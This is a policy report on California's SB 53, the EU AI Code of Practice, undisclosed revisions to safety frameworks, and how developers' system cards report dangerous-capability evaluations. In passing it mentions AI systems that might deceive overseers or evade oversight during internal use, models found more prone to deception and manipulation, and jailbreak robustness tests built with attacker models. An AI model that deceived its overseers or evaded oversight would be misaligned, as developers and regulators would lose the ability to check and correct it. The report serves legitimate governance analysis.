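The committee supported this duty because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. A model that writes much of a company's own code, for example, has opportunities to evade oversight that a customer's chatbot lacks. The committee quoted the Governor's working group on frontier AI, which warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive their overseers and thought oversight should therefore extend to internal testing.

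The duty to provide summaries, like the public report, depends on the developer's own choices. The framework must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, but the law doesn't specify how often or with which tests. If a company made no assessment in a given quarter, it would seem to have nothing to summarise. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and OES must limit access to staff who need to see them.

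Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a February 2026 guide for company lawyers, reported that the state's OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime.

### What the legislature removed

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened the working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener presented his new amendments as building on that report.

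A week later, the bill required more. *SB 53* (2025), the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, contains the text with the amendments Wiener had agreed to make. The table compares that text with the law Newsom signed in September.

| Subject | Bill as amended in July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Results of each risk assessment and each assessment of mitigations, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
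| Thresholds | Whether the model had reached one, and what the developer did about it | No separate item |
| Outside testers | Time and extent of access before release, independence, and limits on their work or on what they could disclose | Extent of involvement |
| Decision to release | Reasoning, process and limitations of the assessments | No separate item |
| Internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to OES |
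| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Framework | Ten subjects "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | How the developer "approaches" ten topics |
| Revenue threshold for these duties | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |

The illustration above would not have met the requirements of the July bill. Company A would have had to explain why its evidence supported a finding of low risk, how long the outside organisation had access to the model and why it decided to release the model. The July bill already let the developer decide, through its own framework, which assessments counted, so the September changes did not introduce that weakness.

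The audits would have partly addressed it. Each year an independent auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework, but not whether the framework's commitments were adequate. The auditor would also have recorded any passages too unclear to assess, which would have discouraged vague drafting. Developers would have had to give auditors all the materials they reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary. The committee chose 2030 because critics had said there were too few qualified auditors.

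The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing of the bill to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025) likewise reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The trade groups' letter supports this account, since in it they thank Wiener for changing the level of detail in frameworks and for moving to summaries in transparency reports.

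Some late changes made the law stricter. The enacted version explicitly requires developers to comply with their frameworks and to review them every year. It also extends the seven basic items to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July bill would have left out.

### Is disclosure enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, though it called the law a good first step. Its main complaint is that nobody systematically checks what companies report, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions and is likely to catch only egregious cases. ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum standard for safety practices. A company could publish a framework saying it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers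 them unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework.

ARI adds that a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty to reduce it. The statute itself imposes no such duty, but a developer that promises in its framework to act on such a risk must do so, at least until it changes the framework.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, rates the law against ten principles for governing AI. It rates three as "partial", including transparency, five as "vague" and two as "absent". Accountability is rated "vague", mainly because the law doesn't require independent audits. Some of the low marks have little to do with evaluations. The law scores zero on data stewardship, for example, because it doesn't address where training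 data comes from, which it was never meant to cover. The analysis also concludes that SB 53 only requires developers to disclose their intentions. That describes the framework better than the transparency report, which must summarise the results of assessments the developer has carried out.

Supporters of the law start from the "evidence dilemma", a term the Assembly committee took from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio. If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may lock in ineffective rules, but if they wait, they may act too late. Supporters argue that making companies disclose what they know gives lawmakers better evidence for the next law, and that letting developers choose their tests allows the tests to improve. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for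 "evidence-generating transparency measures".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, develops this argument. It describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It argues that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The report's writers have close ties to the policy they assess. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the Governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at OES.

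The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. As ARI points out, the working group wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. Its report argued for using third parties because they can draw on far more people than a company employs, notice different problems, and have no commercial stake in the results. The enacted law requires developers to disclose only how far third parties took part in evaluations, so California is relying on developers' own accounts and has postponed most of the verification.

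Like the law, the July bill let developers choose their tests, but it would also have made them disclose how much access outsiders had and why the evidence supported the conclusion. Flexibility therefore doesn't explain why the law requires so little detail. Ziosi and colleagues' case for flexible rules is a good reason not to prescribe benchmarks, but it applies just as well to the July text.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

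If frameworks determine what transparency reports contain, readers need to know when a framework changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study published in September by the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often companies tell them. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn of the change.

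For eight of the pairs, the company published an account of its revisions. These pairs contained 392 material changes. On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 252 of the changes (64%) clearly enough for a reader to know which commitment had changed and in which direction. On a lenient measure, which gives credit for mentioning the general type of change, they missed 118 (30%). The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no such account.

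Across all twelve pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies were also less open about these changes. On the strict measure, they did not identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Zhu gives the example of an early version of OpenAI's framework, which committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the difference. After a change like this, a developer could use fewer outside evaluators and still truthfully state in its transparency report that it had followed its framework.

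The figures depend on difficult judgements. Language models from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, helped to code the changes, and no human other than Zhu coded them independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, which makes the 64% less certain than the 30%. The strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments. Zhu cautions that an unannounced change is not evidence of intent to conceal it.

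SB 53's duty to justify changes has not visibly improved how fully companies disclose them. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing what it changed. He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. They could do this by publishing a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written accounts published with it omitted two on the strict measure. A redline also marks trivial edits, so readers would still have to work out which edits allow the next transparency report to contain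 less.

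## What do developers' system cards report, and have the new duties changed them?

By mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were publishing far more about their safety evaluations than SB 53 requires. Google's card for its latest model covered the subject in one page and referred readers to a longer report on an earlier model. xAI published a few pages, and Mistral published nothing about dangerous capabilities. Meta and xAI disclosed more than they had in 2025, but the new laws are only one of several possible reasons.

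### Six models compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares what nine companies had disclosed about their flagship models by 3 June 2026. Developers have since released newer models. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and the index's grades partly reflect the institute's views. For example, one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The index's notes on the system cards are more useful here than its grades because they list each company's tests and cite the pages.

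The tables below summarise those notes for six of the companies. "None listed" means the notes don't mention an item, although the card might. "Biology" includes chemistry. "AI research" means tests of whether the model could speed up or automate AI development, and "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, such as deception.

| Model | Risks tested | Elicitation | Human baselines | Repeated attempts |
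|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Tools, many attempts, a version with fewer refusals for outside testers | 19 and 12 people with PhDs on two biology tests | 16 per hacking exercise |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Tools, longer reasoning, versions without refusal training | Expert scores in biology, estimated human hours in cyber | 10 per Cybench exercise |
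| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | A mode with longer reasoning; tools, described in the earlier report | Web search in biology, human solutions in AI research | None listed |
| Meta Muse Spark | Biology, cyber, AI research, misalignment | Tools, many attempts, versions without refusal training | None listed; compared with other models | Up to 30 per Cybench exercise |
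| xAI Grok 4.1 | Biology, cyber, deception, sycophancy | A version without safeguards | Some in biology | None listed |
| Mistral Large 3 | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The outside testers in the next table include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The last column gives the number of pages the institute cites on biology, cyber and AI research.

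| Model | Outside testers of capabilities or misalignment | Developer's conclusion | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, CAISI, UK AISI | High capability in biology and cyber, below Critical | 17 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI; Dyno Therapeutics as a partner on one test | Needs strong biological safeguards; below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research | 34 |
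| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Third parties, not named in the notes | Below every critical level; past an early-warning threshold in cyber | 1, plus 9 in the earlier report |
| Meta Muse Spark | None listed | High biological risk before safeguards, moderate or lower with them | 56, including misalignment |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | None listed | No risk level assigned | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | None listed | None listed | 0 |

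Mistral's blanks are striking because it has signed the whole Code, but they don't show a breach. Model Reports are confidential, and it is unconfirmed whether any Mistral model carries systemic risk.

### Tests and elicitation

Developers that report testing for cyber risk can have run very different tests. xAI used Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and a set of questions about hacking. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated computer networks and had it look for exploitable flaws in widely used, well-defended software. It placed the model below Critical, its top level, because GPT-5.5 could not independently produce a complete working attack on such targets. Question sets can't support that conclusion, because a model can know a lot about hacking and still fail to finish an attack.

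Some tests have become too easy. GPT-5.5 solved so many of OpenAI's professional-level hacking exercises that the set can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic reported the same problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 96% on the 35 Cybench exercises it attempted. A high score on an easy test still shows that the model has a skill, but not how skilled it is.

Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, but their scores can't be compared directly. Anthropic measured how often a single attempt succeeded, over ten trials. Meta reported results for between one and 30 attempts, and let the model submit up to 100 answers to each exercise. To compare Anthropic's results with Meta's, a reader would have to use Meta's single-attempt scores and allow for its more generous rule on answers.

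Four of the developers described several ways of drawing out a model's abilities. One of the most important is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used such versions for biology and AI research. Meta used them for biology and for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). xAI also removed its safeguards for testing, but the Future of Life Institute lists no details of xAI's prompts, tools or number of attempts. Removing refusals stops them from lowering the score, but the model may still do badly if it lacks a suitable tool.

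Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more computation for reasoning. In the cyber tests, the model did significantly worse with Deep Think on than off. More computation therefore doesn't guarantee better performance, and a developer that tests only one setting may underestimate its model. Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, and described the result as a lower bound on what Muse Spark could do.

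Developers also published some unflattering results. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, though it found no evidence of severe misalignment. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was more prone to deception and manipulation than its predecessor. xAI set no threshold for either, so readers cannot tell whether it considered the change acceptable.

### Human baselines and uncertainty

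OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench includes a human baseline for comparison with the model's score. Experts wrote out 52 laboratory protocols, and OpenAI set three questions on each. Twelve people with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a reference point. Readers can therefore see whether the model beats a strong human expert, though twelve people is a small sample.

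However, the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of only two or three of them. The test is also small. If its 156 questions were independent, a score of 36% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points at 95% confidence. The real margin is probably wider, because questions about the same protocol aren't independent. If GPT-5.5 had scored 42%, that would have been only weak evidence that it was better than the reference expert.

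The problem is worse with smaller tests. One of OpenAI's tests of AI research has only 20 problems, each of which had delayed its staff by at least a day. Solving one more raises the score by five percentage points. Repeated runs show how much the model's performance varies on these problems, but not how it would do on 20 different ones. The Future of Life Institute's comparison records repeated runs, but not which developers reported margins of error.

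Other evaluations use different baselines and so measure different things. In Google's biology tests, experts compared the model's help with what someone could find on the web, which measures how much the model adds. UK AISI set Claude Opus 4.7 a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person more than ten hours, and estimated that the model got about as far as a person would in five hours. Meta compared Muse Spark with other models, which helps to show whether releasing it would add to existing danger, but not whether it outperforms people.

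The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model's help. The Future of Life Institute lists no new trial for any of the six models. Google instead cited preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories in which novices used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial helps calibrate cheaper tests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could give more help than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

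### Reasons for release

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.5 was the easiest to check. In biology, the model scored below thresholds OpenAI had set in advance for the tests most relevant to its Critical level, though it beat the baselines on some knowledge tests.

Anthropic relied more on judgement. It was unsure whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's lower biological threshold, which concerns known weapons, so it applied strong safeguards as a precaution. Expert testers found the model good at combining published research but overconfident and weak at novel work, which supported Anthropic's view that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

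For AI research, Anthropic asked whether the pace of progress had doubled for a sustained period, and whether the model was close to replacing research staff. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer answered the second question based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic also published scores from research tasks, but did not use them to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Readers therefore don't necessarily learn more about why a company released a model when it publishes more results.

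Google sets an early-warning threshold below each of its critical levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the warning threshold for cyber capabilities, but Google concluded after further testing that the model was still below the critical level. Google also changed the model after the final round of evaluations. It described the changes, but readers have to trust that none of them affected the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version they had tested.

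Meta was the most explicit about the role of safeguards. It could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without them. The case for release therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, which even strong capability tests can't establish alone.

### Studies of card quality

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators range from a model's training data to its use by customers, and only five concern risks. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI search agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores.

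The average was about 41 out of 100, and the scores on risk were lower still:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 12 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable or elevated risk | 7 |
| The outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating a risk evaluation | 1 |
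| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the first row differs from the others for commercial reasons, since high capability scores help sell a model while published risks could increase a company's legal liability. The zero in the last row matters for evaluations because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the skill they test.

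The average had fallen from 58 in 2024, but this comparison exaggerates the decline because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Fewer companies also submitted their own reports (seven, down from 14). Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that transparency declined in 2025 and that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. Although Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2026, their scores describe flagship models from May 2025, so they can't show what happened after SB 53 took effect.

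The more recent *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave xAI about 80%, among the highest scores, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. The studies covered partly different models, with Wan and colleagues scoring Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues reviewing the documents for Grok 4.1. They also weighted topics differently. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the *Atlas* score, so a company can do well while disclosing little about its training data.

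Mamirov and colleagues had three language models label each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and used the majority label. They scored 50 models for less than $3. When Wan and colleagues tested their own AI agent, it found information that people had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant. Such errors would inflate an automated score. The 80% is therefore weaker evidence than the 14, though neither is much evidence of how good xAI's evaluations were.

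Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, in August 2025. They ask developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and human experts performed, and how they interpreted the results. Wan and colleagues cite STREAM among the practices behind their indicators on evaluations. A system card can satisfy only some of these requests. For example, OpenAI's account of TroubleshootingBench covers the construction of the test and the human baseline. xAI compared Grok 4.1 with people and other models in biology but did not use the results to assign it a risk level.

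The Future of Life Institute has tracked one of these items, elicitation, over time. In November 2025 it found descriptions of elicitation methods for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found none for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 4 or the leading models of three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. By the summer of 2026, Meta had described its methods in detail and xAI had mentioned one, while the Chinese companies had still disclosed none. The indicator covers which methods a company mentions, but not how well the company used them.

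### Late and missing cards

Three releases in 2025 drew criticism because their developers published safety information late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

A delay of a few weeks in publishing evaluation results matters because, in the meantime, people are using the model and outsiders can't check the developer's reasons for releasing it. Wan and colleagues gave a point to companies that evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. OpenAI earned the point for o3, its flagship at the time, but Google and xAI did not earn it for Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, respectively.

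xAI has improved its timing. The card for Grok 4.1 carries the date 17 November 2025, the day xAI released the model. Google's improvement is harder to judge. It published detailed framework results for Gemini 3 Pro, but readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card have to rely on that earlier report for most of the methods. This saves repetition if Google used the same tests in the same way. It also leaves readers to work out which details still apply, and they can't do so for any test that Google changed without saying so.

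OpenAI was already publishing system cards for its flagship models in 2025, so its full card for GPT-5.5, also a flagship, doesn't show that the company has changed its practice. A better test would be a minor model that OpenAI released in 2026 and did not consider to be at the frontier.

SB 53 makes OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 less useful, because the law defines a frontier model by its training computation. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used to train GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the law would have covered that release.

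These cases also have a statistical weakness. Critics singled them out because they were unusually poor, and the release after an unusually poor one will often be better even if the company's policy has not changed.

### Traces of the laws

The new laws' influence is clearest in companies' frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and explained that SB 53 requires one. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, closely following the law's list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is another example. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

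The laws' influence is harder to find in system cards, because a card can serve as the SB 53 transparency report without mentioning the law, and the longer cards from 2025 probably already contained most of the required content.

Harmful manipulation is a better test of the Code's influence. The Code requires signatories to assess it as a systemic risk, while SB 53 doesn't cover it. Wan and colleagues note that Google added manipulation to its safety framework, in line with the Code. Google then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in a study with human participants and found that the model was better at changing people's beliefs than a non-AI method. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on voter suppression and political polarisation, even though its own framework sets no threshold for manipulation. The sources reviewed here include no such test from Meta, which has not signed the Code.

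This pattern fits the idea that signing the Code makes a company more likely to report on manipulation, but two facts weaken that explanation. Google was already publishing manipulation research in 2024, before the Code existed. OpenAI has signed the Code, yet the Future of Life Institute lists no manipulation test for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI assessed the risk in a Model Report, the AI Office has that assessment but the public does not.

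Public summaries of Model Reports would show the Code's effect more directly. In its tables on dangerous capabilities, the Future of Life Institute cites system cards and companies' own safety reports, but no such summary. Signatories may still be complying with Measure 10.2, which calls for a summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A developer could argue that its system card makes a separate summary unnecessary. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, when companies had less reason to publish one.

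### Less disclosure in some areas

The new duties have not stopped leading developers from reporting less on some points. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, one on creative biology and one on reconstructing a difficult virus, but none for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models came out after SB 53 took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since its GPT-5 system card. SB 53 allows these omissions because it doesn't require any particular test.

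*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises a more recent card. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data and had added, without explicitly telling users, a safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks. An outside researcher who tests the public model could therefore mistake the effect of the safeguard for a lack of ability. Simula adds that some of the problems are common across the industry and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable ones.

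Page counts give a more mixed picture. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on frontier risks in Anthropic's 122-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 has 34 pages on roughly the same risks, but its cyber section is shorter than that of an earlier card. The institute's November *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites 15 pages on cyber for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including 23 private hacking exercises and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. The Opus 4.7 card has five pages on cyber. Anthropic may have had good reason to drop tests that had become too easy, but readers have fewer results for comparing the two models.

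Expert graders also gave several companies lower grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a B for risk assessment, but both had fallen to C+ by the summer. Google stayed at C+, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to D− despite its new disclosure on elicitation. Graders choose their own weights and may expect more as models become more dangerous, so a lower grade doesn't prove that a company's card got worse.

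### Did the laws cause the changes?

The elicitation indicator provides the best evidence that the new duties changed system cards. Meta and xAI began to report on elicitation, while three Chinese companies that have not signed the Code did not. SB 53 very likely covers xAI, may cover Meta and might not cover the Chinese companies.

But both improvements have other possible explanations. Meta replaced its Llama models with Muse Spark under new leadership, and the Future of Life Institute's graders noticed a change in the company's attitude to advanced AI after the reshuffle. xAI published its Grok 4.1 card about six weeks before SB 53 took effect. It may have been preparing for the law, which Newsom had signed in September, or responding to criticism over Grok 4. A comparison of five companies, only two of which changed, is too small to separate these causes.

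Models also became much more capable. Companies' own safety frameworks require more testing of models that can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, which gives the companies more to report. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including in almost every major operating system and browser. Even without a new law, a developer with such a model would have had strong reasons to publish cyber evaluations, at least to explain to customers and governments why it had restricted access. Incidents and lawsuits add to the pressure to publish, though they may also make companies more careful about what they admit. Competition can encourage or discourage disclosure, because a detailed card may reassure business customers but takes time to write and reveals weaknesses to rivals.

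Wan and colleagues found that eight companies that had signed all or part of the Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than five that had not. Their figures imply averages of about 45 and 34. Most of the gap comes from one signatory, IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to about 38 and the gap to about four points.

The timing also makes it less likely that the Code caused the gap. Wan and colleagues scored flagship models chosen in May 2025, two months before the Commission published the Code. Most of the gap came from information about how people use the models, such as usage policies, and little came from safety evaluations. More plausibly, companies that were already open found it easier to sign the Code. Wan and colleagues concluded that European policy had so far had "minimal impact on corporate transparency".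 One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code, so if anything he had reason to find a larger effect.

The drafters also based much of the Code on what companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage doesn't prove that a company follows the measure, and the final Code reorganised the draft's 16 safety and security commitments into ten. Still, if a company already described its elicitation methods in 2024, a similar description in 2026 is no evidence that the Code changed its behaviour.

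The laws could also keep competition from pushing companies to publish less, an effect that before-and-after comparisons would miss. SB 53 might therefore have succeeded even where a card stayed the same length. Wan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that outside demands matter. More companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft than an earlier study had found, partly because the researchers had asked them about it. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw their initial results and had a chance to respond. Companies apparently held back some information that they were willing to share when asked specifically.

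Signatories to the Code must answer many such questions, but they send the answers to the AI Office. A signatory could therefore give the regulator far more information about its evaluations than it did in 2025 without changing its system card.

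## Which information is asked for twice, and which only once?

A long system card already contains nearly everything California asks for. The EU Model Report covers the same evaluations, usually in more depth, and adds five things that most cards leave out or barely mention: raw transcripts, security against theft, the safety margin, plans for the next models, and the company's own use of the model.

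### Item by item

The table's EU column follows the Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, and numbers such as 7.3 refer to its measures. The California column follows section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, and letters such as (c)(2) refer to its subdivisions. A "typical" card here means one of the longer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

| Item | EU Model Report | California transparency report | Typical system card |
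|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Required: four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies (7.3(1)(a) and (d), Appendix 1.4) | Required in summary: catastrophic risks assessed under the framework ((c)(2)(A)) | Common by choice |
| Results | Required: all that are relevant (7.3(1)(e)) | Required in summary ((c)(2)(B)) | Common by choice |
| Test method | Required (7.3(1)(e)(i)–(iii)) | Absent | Common by choice |
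| Elicitation | Required (7.3(1)(e)(iv)) | Absent | Common by choice |
| Human baselines | Required where applicable (7.3(1)(e)(v)) | Absent | Common by choice |
| Raw samples | Required: at least five per evaluation (7.3(1)(f)) | Absent | Absent, apart from chosen examples |
| External evaluators | Required: access, available reports, reasons for the choice (7.3(1)(g), 7.4) | Required in summary: extent of involvement ((c)(2)(C)) | Common by choice |
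| Safeguards and their tested strength | Required (7.3(1)(d), 7.3(2), Appendix 3.3) | Required in summary, as far as the framework calls for it ((c)(2)(D)) | Common by choice |
| Security | Required (7.3(3)) | Required in summary, as far as the framework calls for it ((c)(2)(D)) | Absent or brief |
| Reasons for release | Required (7.2) | Absent | Common by choice |
| Safety margin | Required (7.2(1), 4.1) | Absent | Mostly absent |
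| Planned next models | Required in outline, for the next six months (7.3(4)) | Absent | Absent |
| Internal use | Required, once the model is going on the market (7.1(2)) | Absent; a separate summary goes to OES ((d)) | Mostly absent |
| Timing | Required by release, with a possible delay of 15 business days (7.7) | Required before or at deployment ((c)(1) and (2)) | At release, common by choice |
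| Updates | Required (7.6) | Required only for a substantially modified model ((c)(1) and (2)) | Common by choice |

The two laws overlap most on risks, results, outside evaluators and safeguards, but even on these topics, what California requires depends on the developer's framework. For example, a developer has to summarise how well its safeguards withstood attack only if its framework includes that test, either in the risk assessment or as a separate step, and the same condition applies to security.

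The EU asks for much more specific information about security. A signatory must set a Security Goal naming the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, and explain how its defences meet that goal. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code's glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The AI Office can judge a company's defences against that description, while someone reading a sentence about encryption in a system card has no standard to judge it by.

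In its EU Model Report, a signatory must outline the techniques and resources it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and describe how later models may differ in what they can do and tend to do. System cards are unlikely to include these plans, because competitors would read them.

### One evaluation in all three documents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test relevant to both biological and cyber risk. The test measured how often Astra refused when someone used a jailbreak to try to get dangerous help. OpenAI had attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, write prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models, then assembled a fixed set of these covering biology, cybersecurity and violence. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which shows whether Astra had only learned to spot familiar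 attacks.

OpenAI ran the test on the model alone, without the filters used in its products. Astra refused a high share of the attacks, more than GPT-5.5 Thinking or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives the rates with 95% confidence intervals.

This is a test of a safeguard, and the Code treats it like any other model evaluation. The table compares OpenAI's description of the test with each part of Measure 7.3(1)(e) to (g).

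| Part of the measure | In OpenAI's description | To add for Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| (e)(i) How the test ran | Fixed prompts from attacker models; no filters | Number of prompts, attempts at each, model settings |
| (e)(ii) Tasks | Three subject areas | The kinds of biological and cyber help the prompts sought |
| (e)(iii) Scoring | Share of attacks refused | Who or what judged an answer unsafe, and how reliably |
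| (e)(iv) Elicitation | Attacks written against earlier models | Whether a capable misuser could attack Astra harder |
| (e)(v) Comparisons | Two earlier models | Astra's own versions; results with the filters on; a human baseline if one applies |
| (f) Samples | None | Five random prompts with Astra's answers, plus any especially revealing ones |
| (g) Access and resources | None | The testers' time, computation and access to the model |

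The missing information on elicitation matters most. The attackers had designed the prompts to defeat the earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. The test is therefore also a weak guide to what would happen if a skilled attacker studied Astra itself. The Code requires testers to match the abilities of the people who would misuse the model.

A second test in the card comes closer to that standard. Attackers can adapt to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passes only if it withstands every attack in a given number of attempts. This is much harder than refusing most prompts in a fixed set. A model that withstands 99% of independent attacks has a 90% chance of withstanding ten of them and a 37% chance of withstanding 100.

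Comparing versions could also matter. The Code's glossary counts variants with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model, so GPT-5.6 Sol is not a version of Astra, but Astra has its own variants. OpenAI trained it to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. Before launch, OpenAI also announced that a group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work that other users would not. The ordinary version's refusal rate is a poor guide to how Astra responds to flagged users or to these testers.

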